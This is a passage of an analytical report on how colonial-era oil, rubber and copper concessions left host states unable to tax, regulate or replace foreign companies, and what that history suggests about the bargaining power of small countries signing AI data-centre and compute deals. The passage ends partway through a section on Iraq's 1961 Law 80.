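# How Resource Concession Companies Captured Host States, and What That Predicts for AI Compute Deals

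## Concessions, state capture and AI compute deals: the basics

A concession is a contract in which a state grants a company rights, usually exclusive, over land, a resource or a public service for a fixed term. From the 1880s to the 1970s, European and American companies grew bananas and rubber, pumped oil and mined diamonds under such contracts, often in states far poorer than their home countries. Some of those states lost the power to tax, regulate or replace the company.

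Governments of smaller countries are now signing long-term contracts for AI data centres. In a compute deal, a government hosts, buys or subsidises AI data-centre capacity supplied by a foreign company. Compute means the processing capacity of AI chips, which suppliers sell or rent by the hour or by the megawatt. The host state is the country where the investment is located, and the home state is the country where the investing company has its headquarters. The home state's government may back the company in a dispute.

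### The parts of a concession

In May 1901, the Shah of Persia (now Iran) granted an oil concession to William Knox D'Arcy, a rich investor living in London. The contract has only eighteen short articles but includes nearly every standard part of a concession. According to the English text in Milestone Documents' *D'Arcy Concession* (1901), D'Arcy received the exclusive right to look for, extract and sell oil and gas for 60 years throughout the empire, except in five northern provinces. The Shah also promised to let nobody else lay a pipeline to the southern coast, so a rival in the north could not export oil by that route.

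In return, the company that D'Arcy was to found owed the government £20,000 in cash, £20,000 in shares and 16 per cent of its annual net profits. *Typical World Petroleum Arrangements* (Smith 1991) lists the 16 per cent as a royalty. Strictly, a royalty is a payment per unit produced, which the company owes whether or not it reports a profit. Persia's share was weaker because it depended on the profit the company reported.

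The company paid no tax on its land or exports and no customs duty on its machinery, and it received uncultivated state land for free. The Shah could appoint a commissioner to look after the government's interests, but the company paid his salary of £1,000 a year. Two arbitrators in Tehran, one chosen by each side, would settle disputes, and an umpire would decide if they disagreed. If the French and Persian texts differed, the French one would prevail. After 60 years the government would receive the buildings and equipment without paying for them.

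No article of D'Arcy's contract set a minimum output. He had to send experts at his own cost, but in the copy of the contract in Qatar Digital Library's *Assurances, Undertakings and Agreements, Etc., Made by Certain Chiefs and Khans* (1926), he decided whether their report justified sending drilling equipment. Smith found that under the early oil concessions, companies generally had the same freedom to drill or leave the land idle, and the state had no part in management.

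### Why governments signed, and why companies asked for so much

*The Case of the Gulf Cooperation Council* (Stevens, 2020) describes the Gulf economies before oil as subsistence farming, pearl fishing and some trade. They had no local capital to risk on drilling and no local engineers to do it. D'Arcy's contract reserved the company's jobs for Persians, apart from the managers, engineers, borers and foremen. The state could also have little control over its own territory. In 1905, D'Arcy's syndicate made an agreement, reproduced by Qatar Digital Library, directly with the Bakhtiari, a tribal confederation in the south. The Persian government refused to recognise it.

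Bin Salman (2002), in *King 'Abd al-'Aziz' Negotiations with Concessionaire Oil Companies in Saudi Arabia*, recounts how the Saudi king, who urgently needed cash, bargained with Standard Oil of California (Socal) in 1933. He asked for 100,000 gold pounds on signature, an annual rent of 30,000 and at least 200,000 a year in royalties. He accepted an initial 50,000, a rent of 5,000 and a royalty of four gold shillings a ton, with a further 100,000 once Socal found oil in commercial quantities. The Depression had hurt Socal, and the king had excluded the other bidders for reasons of his own.

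The companies had a case for favorable terms, because exploration was risky. An earlier British syndicate won a Saudi concession in the 1920s, spent all its money and found nothing, and the king withdrew its rights in 1928. D'Arcy had no commercial oil after three years of spending, and the British government asked another firm, Burmah Oil, to help him. According to Encyclopaedia Iranica, George Curzon, then viceroy of India, had predicted that the venture would fail. Socal drilled six disappointing wells before the seventh struck oil in 1938. An investor facing these odds wanted a long exclusive term and a low charge on each ton, since a few successes had to pay for many dry holes. Once a field was producing, the risk had fallen, but the contract still had decades to run. Raymond Vernon's idea of the obsolescing bargain, in which bargaining power passes to the host after the company has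 sunk its money, starts from that change.

Home states had their own motives. Britain moved its warships from coal to oil around the start of the First World War and had no oil at home. Stevens writes that British officials saw oil income for the Gulf's ruling families as a guarantee of their loyalty.

Six companies recur in this history:

- United Fruit, an American company dating from 1899, grew bananas in Central America and controlled railways and ports there.
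- Anglo-Persian Oil, established in 1909, took over D'Arcy's rights and obligations, according to a memorandum in Qatar Digital Library's *File 82/34 II (F 94) APOC Concession*. The British government became its majority shareholder, and it later became BP.
- Aramco grew out of Socal's 1933 concession and by the end of 1946 belonged to four American oil companies.
- Iraq Petroleum was a consortium of British, Dutch, French and American firms with a 75-year concession in Iraq.
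- Firestone, the American tyre maker, obtained a million acres of Liberia for rubber in 1926, for 99 years and almost free of tax, as Liberia Past and Present relates.
- De Beers, the diamond company that Cecil Rhodes founded in southern Africa in 1888, later mined Botswana's diamonds in partnership with its government.

### Three tests of capture

A state is captured when it cannot in practice tax, regulate or replace a company, even if it wants to. Most host states kept the legal power to do so throughout. Iran used its power in 1951, when Mohammad Mossadegh's government nationalised the oil company's operations. The American and British governments then orchestrated the coup that removed him, and Stevens reports that other rulers in the region remembered it when their own people called for nationalisation. *The Emergence of Private Authority in the Oil Industry* (Intakanok, 2010) treats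 the concessions of Iran, Iraq, Kuwait and Saudi Arabia as a case of private authority, in which companies took on functions that people normally associate with governments.

The Gulf governments of the 1950s could change the terms of their concessions only slightly. Stevens explains that their only real way to raise revenue was to increase production, but the companies decided how much to pump. Because world capacity exceeded demand, the companies held output down to protect the price.

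A state with a claim on a company's net profits needs to check the company's accounts, and a commissioner on the company's payroll is poorly placed to do that. In Liberia, the state's own finances came under inspection instead. A $5 million loan accompanied the Firestone concession, and under it an American financial adviser and his staff supervised Liberia's customs and internal revenue, according to the Office of the Historian's *Section IV.—Liberia (Art. 138 to 140)*.

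One test of a host state's position is whether it can keep the asset running without the company. In 1972 the Gulf states negotiated part ownership of their operating companies, and Kuwait was soon pressing for full ownership. Qatar and Abu Dhabi declined to follow because their governments judged that they lacked the managers and engineers to take over completely, which was embarrassing to admit among rivals. Both had already won a large change in their terms by then, so a state can negotiate successfully and still be unable to run the asset itself.

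A state can be underpaid without being captured. Saudi Arabia's royalty of four gold shillings came to about 22 cents a barrel. In 1948 the king obtained 27 cents for Aramco's offshore area, and in 1949 he got 55 cents, plus a quarter of net profits, from Paul Getty's company for land that Aramco had given up. Bin Salman, a grandson of the king and a deputy oil minister when he wrote, credits these gains to the king's skill. His account calls for some caution, because each improvement came with new territory while the old royalty still applied to the original area. Still, the kingdom had ways to respond to being underpaid, whereas a captured state might receive a fair price and be unable to respond when it stopped being fair.

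Bribery is also different, because a later government with its own auditors and engineers can reverse a decision that a company bought from a minister. Many political scientists reserve the phrase "state capture" for firms that buy laws and officials in this way. Under the three questions, a state can also be captured when its officials are honest but still cannot act.

### What a data centre is made of, and who supplies it

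An AI data centre has several layers, and the host state's position differs in each. The bottom layer is land and power, which the host usually controls or regulates. The next is a building with cooling and network connections, which houses servers with specialised chips. Cloud software divides work among the chips and manages customers' access, and the AI models run on top of it.

Foreign suppliers dominate AI computing, from chips to models. Snow, in *The myth of AI independence*, puts Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at roughly 90 per cent and names two other American firms, Dell and Supermicro, as the main server makers. Washington decides who may buy the most advanced chips through export licences, which are permissions to ship controlled goods abroad. Subscription software can let a supplier update or disable a system remotely. Azeez (2026), in *Southeast Asia’s costly AI bargain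 with US tech giants*, cites Washington's suspension of foreign access to Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, as evidence that local partners have little control.

The history of oil concessions is an imperfect guide to whether a host state could run a data centre alone. A government that took over an oilfield had the oil and needed people who could extract it, whereas the chips in a data centre age within years and the software might stop running after a takeover.

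Vendors and governments often describe such projects as "sovereign AI", meaning AI capacity that a government claims to control. The scope of that control varies from deal to deal. In *Sovereign AI* (2025), Singh and Sengupta divide the idea into data, compute, models and norms, and a country can be strong in one and dependent in the rest. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) treats sovereignty as a range from full domestic control to managed interdependence with foreign providers. On that view, a foreign company's presence is weak evidence that the state lacks control, and one has to look at the contract to see which functions the state can actually perform.

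### Three types of compute deal

The compute deal closest to the old concession is one for a foreign-owned data centre campus that serves customers abroad. Trinidad and Tobago, with 1.5 million people, has signed agreements with American technology companies for data centres, the first such agreements in the Caribbean according to GZERO Media's *Small countries are betting big on AI data centers*. Training a model is one very long computation that can run far from users, so companies can put it wherever they find power, land and cables. Inference, the work of answering users' questions, has to happen nearer the users. Malaysia attracts both, and some of its data centres serve customers across the border in Singapore, where land and power are scarce.

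Under a campus deal, the investor normally carries the risk that customers will not come. The host supplies electricity, water and perhaps tax relief, and hopes for revenue and jobs.

In another type of deal, the host government itself buys the capacity. It may sign a purchase guarantee, which is a promise to pay for a fixed amount each year whether or not anyone uses it. The risk that the capacity goes unused then moves from the company to the taxpayer. The European Union, though a large host, has moved partway toward this arrangement. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) describes the public support for these data centres, each of which needs at least €4–5 billion of investment, as guaranteed demand.

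A special zone is a territory where the host applies different tax, customs or legal rules to the operator. It has much the same effect as the exemption article in D'Arcy's contract, but it covers a site instead of an empire. Large planned sites, such as the 5,000-acre "technopolis" that Kenya is building outside Nairobi with Chinese funding, are well suited to becoming special zones.

Real agreements mix the types. OpenAI's Stargate project in Norway promises priority access to Norwegian start-ups and researchers and offers surplus capacity to customers in Britain and northern Europe. For each clause, a negotiator can still ask who pays if demand fails and whose law applies in a dispute.

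### Sovereign AI and Middle Eastern oil

*The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest comparison of these deals with the oil concessions. The team, which includes computer scientists and a historian, read the posts that Nvidia had tagged "sovereign" on its corporate blog up to December 2025, along with material from cloud companies and model developers. They compared this material with histories of the American and British oil companies in the Middle East before nationalisation. They argue that companies now sell sovereignty as a product, and so get to decide what the word means.

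For chips and buildings, the parallel is in how companies sell the deals. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, tells governments that every country needs sovereign AI, and the company calls its projects partnerships. Aramco spoke of an "Arabian-American Partnership" and hired historians and political scientists to describe its part in building the Saudi nation. The monarchy also liked this story because it supported the king's territorial claims. Yew and colleagues suspect a similar exchange today, in which governments can announce technological leadership and companies get land and electricity.

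The disputes between the Anglo-Persian Oil Company and Iran offer a parallel for cloud services. When Iran contested who should control the oil, the company responded with formulas for calculating the government's share, which shifted the argument to how to do the calculation. Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which hold two thirds of the world cloud market, now offer European customers encryption and local storage as "sovereignty controls". These features may protect data quite well, but the supplier can still cut a customer off and is still subject to American law.

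In BP's Gulf operations of the 1950s, Europeans and Americans held the positions of authority while local people did the manual work. Labour for AI models can be similarly unequal. Developers present models in neglected languages as a way to preserve cultures, but the people who label the training data may earn very little. The data company Scale AI paid $21.55 an hour for work in German and $1.43 for work in Telugu, an Indian language.

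Yew and colleagues also ask why oil states remained dependent after taking ownership. They partly blame training that mostly taught local staff to operate particular vendors' machines, while research and engineering stayed abroad. Nvidia has trained more than 100,000 AI developers in India, and commercial use of its NeMo software for building models requires a paid licence priced by the number of chips. Yew and colleagues advise measuring whether such programmes teach skills that would still be useful after a change of supplier, much as Aramco began scoring its suppliers on local training and research after it came under Saudi ownership.

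Most of this evidence is marketing material and existing scholarship, so it better supports claims about how companies present the deals than claims about what governments have signed away, which would require seeing the contracts. Yew and colleagues acknowledge a larger limit, which is that oil companies paid to extract a resource from a country, while AI companies say they are bringing one that any country can grow for itself. The researchers reply that this claim can hide the extraction of data, energy and land. That is possible, but how much a given deal extracts depends on its terms.

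### The case that the comparison misleads

In *'Sovereign AI' is political branding*, the AI investor Nathan Benaich (2025) harshly criticizes sovereign AI and calls the result digital colonialism. But he ends by distinguishing AI from oil and steel, because AI depends on worldwide flows of data, chips, software and talent that no country can reproduce alone. If he is right, it is unfair to fault a small host for failing to run everything itself, since rich countries cannot do that either.

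Governments also expect gains from hosting data centres. Officials in Trinidad and Tobago promised more than 5,000 jobs, though critics there asked what the island would get in return for its power and water. Smaller nations argue that domestic machines give local firms and researchers, who are otherwise last in line, cheaper and more reliable access to computing. A country with spare electricity could earn export income by selling computation abroad instead of raw energy. *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, a World Bank working paper (Lokshin, 2026), reports that cloud computing exports exceed $9 billion a year and that foreign investment in data centres passed $310 billion in 2025.

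Lokshin's model of 85 countries also shows how the economics of compute differ from those of oil. Gulf oil was so cheap to produce that the gap between cost and price was enormous, and most of the long dispute between companies and governments was about how to divide it. Compute has no such gap tied to location, because hardware makes up about 90 per cent of the unit cost and has a world price. Production costs therefore differ between countries by only 12 to 20 per cent. Kyrgyzstan is the cheapest potential producer in the model but has 5 megawatts of installed capacity, while Malaysia, India and Brazil attract far more investment despite ranking in the middle on cost.

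A host of this kind has less for a company to take than Saudi Arabia had, but also less bargaining power, because the company can find nearly the same costs elsewhere. Its bargaining power is greater when companies are short of sites. Jesse Marks, in AGSI's *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer*, cites a Gallup poll in which 70 per cent of Americans opposed AI data centres in their area, and describes Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates competing for projects pushed abroad by this opposition and the strained American grid.

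According to Lokshin, buyers mainly want credibility from a foreign site, including stable regulation, enforceable data rules and dependable power contracts. This complicates the first test of capture, because a government that can rewrite its terms at will may scare off the customers it hoped to serve. If it gives up that power to reassure them, it may be unable to get it back twenty years later.

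## Judging who holds the bargaining power, and for how long

### Vernon's obsolescing bargain

A government that signs away its freedom to change the terms may still regain it if Raymond Vernon's idea of the obsolescing bargain holds. Vernon, an economist at Harvard Business School, set it out in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). Eden, Lenway and Schuler call it the best-known model of relations between multinational companies and host governments in *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (2004).

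At the start the company has the advantage. It can invest elsewhere, the host lacks capital and skills, and nobody knows how much oil or ore is in the ground, so the host offers low taxes and a long contract. The company then spends its money on wells, shafts and railways that it cannot move, which Eden and colleagues compare to hostages. If the project succeeds, the risk that justified the terms is gone, and voters see a foreign firm earning large profits under a contract that now looks too generous. By then, local officials and engineers have also learned how the business works. When the government asks for more money, the company usually pays, because leaving would cost more than paying.

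Suppose a well costs $100 million to drill, earns $30 million a year for ten years and costs $5 million a year to run. An investor who needs a 10 per cent return on the $100 million has to keep about $16 million a year after running costs, so before drilling the government can ask for at most about $9 million a year. After drilling, the company can't recover the $100 million by leaving. It is better off staying as long as it earns anything above its running costs, so the government can now take almost $25 million a year.

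This shift happens only if the company has little left to invest, the host can sell the output and can run the asset or find someone else who can, and the home state is unwilling to send troops. FREE Policy Briefs' *Investing, Producing and Paying Taxes Under Weak Property Rights* (2022) treats the last condition as the one that changed after the Second World War. Expropriation seemed impossible while British, French and American armies stood behind the oil companies, and it became possible as those powers weakened.

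### Copper in Chile

The political scientist Theodore Moran used Chile's copper industry to study how companies defend themselves once their bargaining power declines. He interviewed managers in New York and Santiago between 1969 and 1972, while Chile was taking over the mines. Two American companies owned most of the industry. Anaconda had the open-pit mine at Chuquicamata, and Kennecott had El Teniente, the largest underground copper mine in the world.

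For a long time Chile had very little control over the terms. In 1940 the Roosevelt administration fixed the American copper price at 12 cents a pound, and Chilean copper sold in the United States for 11.5 cents until 1950, well below the London price. *Expropriation Without Compensation* (Edwards, 2025) points out that the lower price reduced profits and therefore Chile's tax revenue. By 1955 Chile was strong enough to pass a new copper law after hard negotiations. The law replaced a flat 65 per cent tax on profits with a rate of 75 per cent, which fell towards 50 per cent for a company that doubled its output.

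Anaconda had promised large new investments in Chile if the investment climate was good, and it expanded. According to Moran (1973), in *Transnational Strategies of Protection and Defense by Multinational Corporations*, Kennecott told the Chilean Congress that it planned nothing substantial, even with the incentives. The difference made business sense because Anaconda earned 67 per cent of its profits in Chile, while Kennecott earned only 13 per cent there and had large low-cost reserves in the United States. Anaconda invested $347 million in Chile between 1945 and 1965, and Kennecott invested $53 million. Robert Haldeman, who ran Kennecott's Chilean operations from the mid-1950s, thought nationalisation was only a matter of time.

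These figures come from *How Kennecott Succeeded in a Long-term Plan to Cut its Losses* (2011), an unsigned web text that appears to reproduce much of Moran's article and gives the fullest account of what Kennecott did next. By the early 1960s El Teniente needed a large investment to keep output from falling, and Kennecott did not want to risk its own money. In 1964 the new president, Eduardo Frei, proposed "Chileanization", under which the state would buy into the mines. Kennecott surprised his negotiators by offering 51 per cent of El Teniente. In return it asked for a management contract of at least ten years, a cut in its tax rate from over 80 per cent to 44 per cent, and a revaluation of the mine from $69 million to $286 million.

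The expansion was to raise output from 189,000 to 280,000 tons a year. Kennecott arranged the financing so that a seizure would hurt as many outsiders as possible.

| Source of money for the expansion | Amount | Who would lose from a seizure |
|---|---|---|
| Chile's payment for its 51 per cent, which Kennecott lent to the new joint company | $80 million | The US government, which insured the sum against expropriation |
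| Loan from the US Export-Import Bank | $110 million | The same government, as lender |
| Long-term sales contracts sold to a group of European banks | $30 million | Banks and copper buyers in Europe |
| Long-term sales contracts sold to a group of Japanese institutions | $15 million | Lenders and copper buyers in Japan |
| Chile's state copper corporation | $24 million | Chile |

Kennecott put in no new money of its own. Customers signed contracts to buy future copper, and banks paid cash up front for the right to collect the customers' payments, so the banks would get their money back only if the mine kept delivering. The Chilean state also guaranteed the $80 million and the Export-Import Bank loan under New York law, so Kennecott could sue Chile abroad. Haldeman said the aim was that nobody could expropriate Kennecott without upsetting "customers, creditors, and governments on three continents".

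Kennecott's defence did not save the mine. Copper rose from 31 cents a pound in 1964 to 47.5 cents in 1969, and the left argued that Chile would have kept the whole gain if it had nationalised the mines. Anaconda, which had refused to sell in 1967, gave up 51 per cent of its two main mines in 1969. After Salvador Allende became president in 1970, the Chilean Congress voted unanimously to nationalise the mines by constitutional amendment, because an amendment would cancel the earlier contracts. Moran writes that Kennecott had expected Frei's successor to be a Christian Democrat or a conservative, on whom some foreign pressure might work. It had not foreseen that both parties would support nationalisation.

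Kennecott did much better at recovering its money. Chile took over the mines' debts, about $700 million, including those Kennecott had designed to be hard to repudiate. By Moran's count, Kennecott received about $115 million in profits between 1964 and 1970 from Chilean operations with an initial net worth of $69 million, plus at least $93 million in loan repayment and interest. Moran notes that the scheme was expensive, because selling contracts to banks spreads risk among more parties without reducing it.

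Chile set compensation at the book value of the mines minus "excessive profits", which Allende defined as anything above 12 per cent of book value a year since 1955. By this formula, Kennecott owed Chile $310 million. The company objected that the $410 million deducted for excessive profits exceeded its entire income from El Teniente over those years, $253 million. Edwards recalculated with a 14 per cent threshold and market-based valuations, and found that Chile owed the company between $30 million and $72 million for El Teniente.

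His paper also expresses the companies' best argument for high returns as an equation. Let *r* be the return an investor can get in a safe country, *p* the yearly chance of expropriation and *β* the share of the asset's value that the host would pay in compensation. To do as well in the risky country, the investor needs a return there of (*r* + *p*(1 − *β*)) / (1 − *p*(1 − *β*)). With Kennecott's worldwide return of 11.6 per cent, a 10 per cent chance of expropriation and half compensation, this comes to about 17.5 per cent. (Edwards gives 22 per cent, which does not follow from his formula.) Kennecott's return in Chile averaged 32 per cent after his corrections, so on these assumptions expropriation risk would account for a little over a quarter of the gap between its Chilean and worldwide returns.

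Chile could also run the mines. Moran reports output of about 712,000 tons in 1971, 13 per cent above the companies' best year but far below the 1,054,000 tons planned under private management, and at a higher cost per ton. Buyers did not need the companies either, because copper sells at a price set on the London Metal Exchange. Iraq had more trouble selling the oil it nationalised in 1972, because Japan would not buy it until Iraq settled with the former owners. In a declassified assessment, the CIA estimated that Chile could gain up to $1.2 billion in foreign exchange by 1976, on top of $4.6 billion, if it paid nothing and lost no output, but considered those conditions unlikely. The junta that overthrew Allende in 1973 settled with both companies the next year, paying Anaconda $253 million of its $325 million claim and Kennecott $68 million of $276 million, apparently in addition to the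 loan.

Bargaining power in Chile shifted toward the state between 1955 and 1971, which is consistent with Vernon's argument, but some of it also returned to a company. Kennecott won a tax cut in the 1960s, decades after sinking its first shaft, because the mine needed new investment. A host keeps its advantage only while an existing project can run without new investment.

### When governments seize oil

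Estimating how often a shift in bargaining power ends in seizure requires evidence from more than one country. Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin (2011), in *Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector*, studied oil nationalisations worldwide from 1960 to 2006. In a VoxEU summary of an earlier version, they counted 73 nationalisations of foreign-owned producers up to 2002. They compared the timing of nationalisations with the oil price relative to its long-run trend, and with one measure of democracy and one of constraints on the executive.

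Nationalisation was more likely when the oil price was high and institutions were weak. The same state was also more likely to seize oil companies in periods when its own checks and balances had weakened. The foreign companies were usually more efficient, and a government could have left them in place and taxed them more as the price rose. The economists argue that seizures happened anyway because no outsider can enforce such a tax contract, since the government is both a party to it and its enforcer. A company is safe only as long as the government values its future efficiency more than the immediate gain from seizing it, and a high price makes that gain larger.

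The effect of price is hard to separate from the other circumstances of the 1970s, when most of the seizures took place. Oil was expensive, but British and American power in the Middle East was also receding, and governments were copying one another. Mahdavi (2014), in *Why do leaders nationalize the oil industry?*, followed 65 producing countries from 1945 to 2005 and found that this copying mattered alongside price and institutions. Nationalisation was also more likely when people thought the revenue was shared unfairly, and companies could lower the risk by proposing new terms themselves.

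Stroebel and van Benthem (2013), in *Resource Extraction Contracts Under Threat of Expropriation*, studied how the threat of seizure affects the contracts that oil companies sign with governments. A company with many fields can bear a fall in the oil price better than a government that lives on oil revenue, so a good contract would give the government steady payments and leave the price risk with the company. But the company then keeps most of the gain when the price jumps, which is when the government is most tempted to seize the field. A state that cannot credibly promise not to seize it will only get a contract whose payments rise and fall with the price.

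To test this, they used tax software from the consultancy Wood Mackenzie, covering 2,468 contracts in 38 countries. For each contract, they held output fixed, varied the oil price and calculated how much of each extra dollar went to the government. A small share means the company carries the price risk. Among contracts with private companies, governments whose executives were more constrained by one standard deviation (a typical difference between countries) took about 5 cents less of each extra dollar, and so had better insurance. Countries with more experience producing oil had slightly worse insurance, as the theory predicts, because they lose less by throwing the company out.

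They then looked at expropriations, using 2,641 yearly observations of countries producing oil or gas. An oil price one standard deviation higher was associated with a 0.84 percentage point higher yearly chance of expropriation, and more accumulated production experience was associated with a 0.79 point higher chance. The second result is the closest statistical support for Vernon's claim that hosts gain power by learning.

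Stroebel and van Benthem call their contract results suggestive rather than causal, because an unobserved factor may affect both the contracts and the institutions. Their sample contains no contracts from the Gulf or Latin America, where companies and governments fought over many of the best-known concessions. They also criticise Guriev and colleagues for including countries that had no oil production to seize. When they removed those countries and controlled for income and production, the effect of constraints on the executive was no longer statistically significant, although another index of investment risk still mattered.

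Both studies followed countries from year to year, not the age of each investment, so neither directly tests Vernon's central claim that power shifts as an investment gets older. They also count seizures, but a host with bargaining power can often get better terms without seizing anything, as Libya did in 1970.

Companies adapt as well. The FREE brief found that major oil companies delay investment, output and tax payments by about two years in countries with weak institutions, compared with countries where institutions are strong. Holding back some of these benefits gives the government a reason to keep its side of the deal. A host that judges its bargaining position only by what the company has already invested will overlook the money the company has yet to spend.

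### What Lokshin's model means for a host of data centres

A country that hosts data centres starts with less bargaining power than an oil state had, because production costs in Lokshin's trade model vary little between countries. The model adds two costs for selling compute abroad, the signal delay caused by distance and the discount demanded by buyers who distrust the producing country's laws or politics. Lokshin also corrected for energy subsidies, which make some countries look cheaper than they are.

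If a unit of compute costs $100 in the cheapest country, it costs at most $120 in the most expensive, so a country in the middle of the ranking can raise its charges by only a few dollars before another site becomes cheaper. When Lokshin also accounts for distrust, several of the cheapest producers lose nearly all their sales to rich countries.

The cost of borrowing matters more than power prices. An operator that borrows locally in a developing country may pay an interest rate 10 percentage points higher than a large American cloud company does, which adds about $0.29 to the hourly cost of an AI chip. That is roughly four times the full range of electricity costs among the twenty cheapest producers. A government that took over a data centre would therefore lose the company's cheap finance as well as its engineers, and would need that finance again whenever the chips wore out.

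Selling compute also depends more than selling copper on credibility with buyers, which Lokshin considers the main constraint. Chile could nationalise its mines and still sell copper, since copper buyers do not care much who mined it. Compute buyers hand over their data and depend on the service every day, so they will notice if the government rewrites a contract with the operator.

The model is a calibrated calculation that compares costs across locations, so it cannot show what a company would concede once it had built. It also focuses on the price of electricity, while companies in a hurry may care more about connecting to the grid quickly. A host with spare grid capacity and a short connection queue can have more bargaining power than its cost ranking suggests.

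### What a company loses by leaving

Comparing what a company would give up by walking away shows how Vernon's theory applies to data centres. The following figures are this report's own calculations, using the round assumptions that each project costs $1,000 million and earns a normal return of 10 per cent.

- The oil field pays a steady income for 30 years, the same project life that Edwards used to value the Chilean mines.
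- The data centre consists of $900 million of chips, which last five years, and $100 million of buildings and power equipment, which last 20 years. With a modest electricity bill, this split makes hardware about 90 per cent of the yearly cost, as in Lokshin's model. He gives no lifetime for the chips in this form, so the five years is an assumption.

The loss is the present value of the income the company would still have earned, assuming it either leaves all the chips behind or ships them all out for use elsewhere.

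| The company leaves | Oil field | Data centre, chips left behind | Data centre, chips shipped out |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of year 1 | $994 million | $851 million | $98 million |
| End of year 5, before buying new chips | $963 million | $89 million | $89 million |
| End of year 6, a year after buying new chips | $953 million | $839 million | $87 million |
| End of year 10, before buying new chips again | $903 million | $72 million | $72 million |

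After ten years the oil company still has 90 per cent of its original stake to lose, so the government can press it in any year. The data centre company's stake is large just after it installs chips but shrinks until it has to replace them. At the end of year 5 it is almost a new investor again, with $900 million to spend and a choice of countries, so Vernon's sequence starts over with every generation of chips.

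Some of the assumptions favour this result. If buildings and power equipment make up $400 million of the cost instead of $100 million, the company loses $357 million by leaving at the end of year 5 and $289 million at the end of year 10. An oil field whose output declines quickly would be worth less in year 10 than the table shows. The figures leave out penalties for breaking power or lease contracts, which could make leaving much more expensive. Companies may also replace chips in batches, which would smooth the peaks.

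The column for chips shipped out is an extreme case, since export rules or a seizure could keep them in the country. But a host gains less from seizing a data centre than from seizing an oil well, because the data centre may lose its software, spare parts and customers. The company could lose $850 million while the host gained far less.

The dates matter more to a negotiator than the averages, because the host is strongest in the months after a large delivery of chips and weakest when the next order is due. Armenia's planned installation is a $4 billion investment with 50,000 chips, according to Lokshin, so the next replacement would be a multi-billion-dollar decision that the company could use to reopen the terms, as Kennecott did with its expansion. A host can address this at signing by requiring the company to replace the chips or make a payment if it does not.

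### Announced sites that companies dropped

The calculation starts once a company has built something, but some companies leave earlier. During President Trump's state visit in 2025, Microsoft agreed to lease computing capacity at a planned data centre in Loughton, north-east of London, from Nscale, a British start-up backed by Nvidia. Keir Starmer, then prime minister, presented the site as the country's largest sovereign AI data centre. Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Pulls Out of UK Data Centre Deal, Setback for AI Ambitions* (2026) reports that Microsoft withdrew in October 2026.

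Microsoft seems to have left the project mainly because of delays in getting electricity. Williams (2026) reports in *Data center, Microsoft abandons the Nscale project* that the grid operator had said it could not connect the site before the next decade, and Patrizio (2026) gives the same explanation in *Microsoft exits UK AI data center project over electricity delays*. Microsoft said its decision concerned a single site and that it remained committed to its partnership with Nscale. Nscale still intended to build and was looking for other sources of energy, but it had lost its main customer while preparing to raise $3 billion on the stock market, as Dina (2026) notes in *Microsoft reportedly quits Nscale’s UK data centre before IPO*.

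Britain is a rich country with trusted courts, so on Lokshin's main criterion it should have been an attractive host. But the site failed a simpler requirement, an available supply of electricity. Microsoft was a future tenant there, not the owner, and had bought no chips for the site. Unlike an oil company, it could leave without losing any of the assets counted in the table, and the start-up was left with the project.

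OpenAI's Stargate UK project had an even weaker start. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI never visited its Stargate UK site, Guardian finds*, reported in July that the company had apparently not visited a key site before announcing the project, and that an earlier investigation had found a scaffolding yard where the supercomputer was meant to stand. Large proposed investments, such as OpenAI's $25 billion for a Stargate complex in Argentina, are a poor guide to bargaining power until somebody has ordered equipment.

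Between the announcement and the first delivery of chips, the host may be the party with money at risk. A government that clears land, reserves grid capacity or builds a substation for one company cannot move that investment, while the company has so far spent almost nothing and can threaten to leave unless it gets better terms. A government can limit this risk by spending in step with the company, or by making sure that the land and the grid connection would suit another tenant.

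## Limiting the area, the years and the exclusive rights

A host can also protect itself by granting a smaller area, a shorter term or fewer exclusive rights at the start. This limits how much a company can hold without using it. A company with oil in several countries may want land it has no plan to drill, to keep competitors from drilling there.

### Iraq Petroleum's hold on Iraq

In March 1925 Iraq, then under British control, gave the consortium later called Iraq Petroleum a 75-year concession over the provinces of Baghdad and Mosul. As a safeguard, the contract let the company choose only 24 plots of eight square miles each for itself and required it to auction another 24 every year to anyone who wanted them. But the company ran the auctions and kept the proceeds, so it could outbid any rival by paying itself. No auction ever took place. In 1931 Iraq accepted extra payments, loans and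 a promise of two pipelines in exchange for replacing the plots with a single area of about 32,000 square miles, compared with 192 for the company's original 24 plots. Through later contracts, companies with the same owners gained rights over nearly all the rest of the country.

The owners of Iraq's oil concession had other oil to sell. BP, Shell and a French company each held 23.75 per cent, two American firms shared another 23.75 per cent, and the broker Calouste Gulbenkian had 5 per cent. BP also produced in Iran. After the Second World War, American companies owned all of Saudi Arabia's output and half of Kuwait's, so they gained more by expanding there. *Oil Companies Hold Down Production in Iraq* (Blair, 1977) reports that the group limited production to fields covering half of 1 per cent of Iraq's area, though the French company pressed for more production. Iran produced a little more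 than twice as much oil as Iraq in 1936 and seven times as much in 1948.

A duty to drill did not always help. In Syria, where Iraq Petroleum wanted a similar concession, its general manager wrote that the company was meeting the letter of the law by drilling shallow wells where there was "no danger of striking oil". Blair also cites a 1967 American intelligence report, according to which the company had plugged Iraqi wells capable of producing 50,000 barrels a day and kept them secret to avoid weakening its negotiating position.

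The same report gives commercial reasons for leaving some fields alone. They were far from any pipeline, and the company already had more oil than it could sell from fields connected to one. According to the Oil & Gas Journal's *Study sizes up Iraq's reserves, exploration status, production potential*, the group's exploration had found 39 billion recoverable barrels before 1961, of which it had produced 3 billion. At the 1960 rate of output, the rest would have lasted about a century.

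### Law 80 and what it cost

Abd al-Karim Qasim, the army officer who led Iraq after the 1958 revolution, negotiated with the company over its unused land until talks broke down in October 1961. On 11 December his government issued Law 80, which took back more than 99.5 per cent of the concession area. The company kept the fields it was already working and had three months to hand over its geological data for the rest. *The End of the Concessionary Regime* (Wolfe-Hunnicutt, 2011) links the timing to Qasim's falling popularity and his new war with Kurdish rebels. The company's biggest loss was North Rumaila, near Basra. The company estimated that the whole Rumaila field held about 10 billion barrels, more than a third of Iraq's proven reserves.

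Iraq's output grew much more slowly than its neighbours' over the next decade, as the American government figures that Wolfe-Hunnicutt reproduces show.

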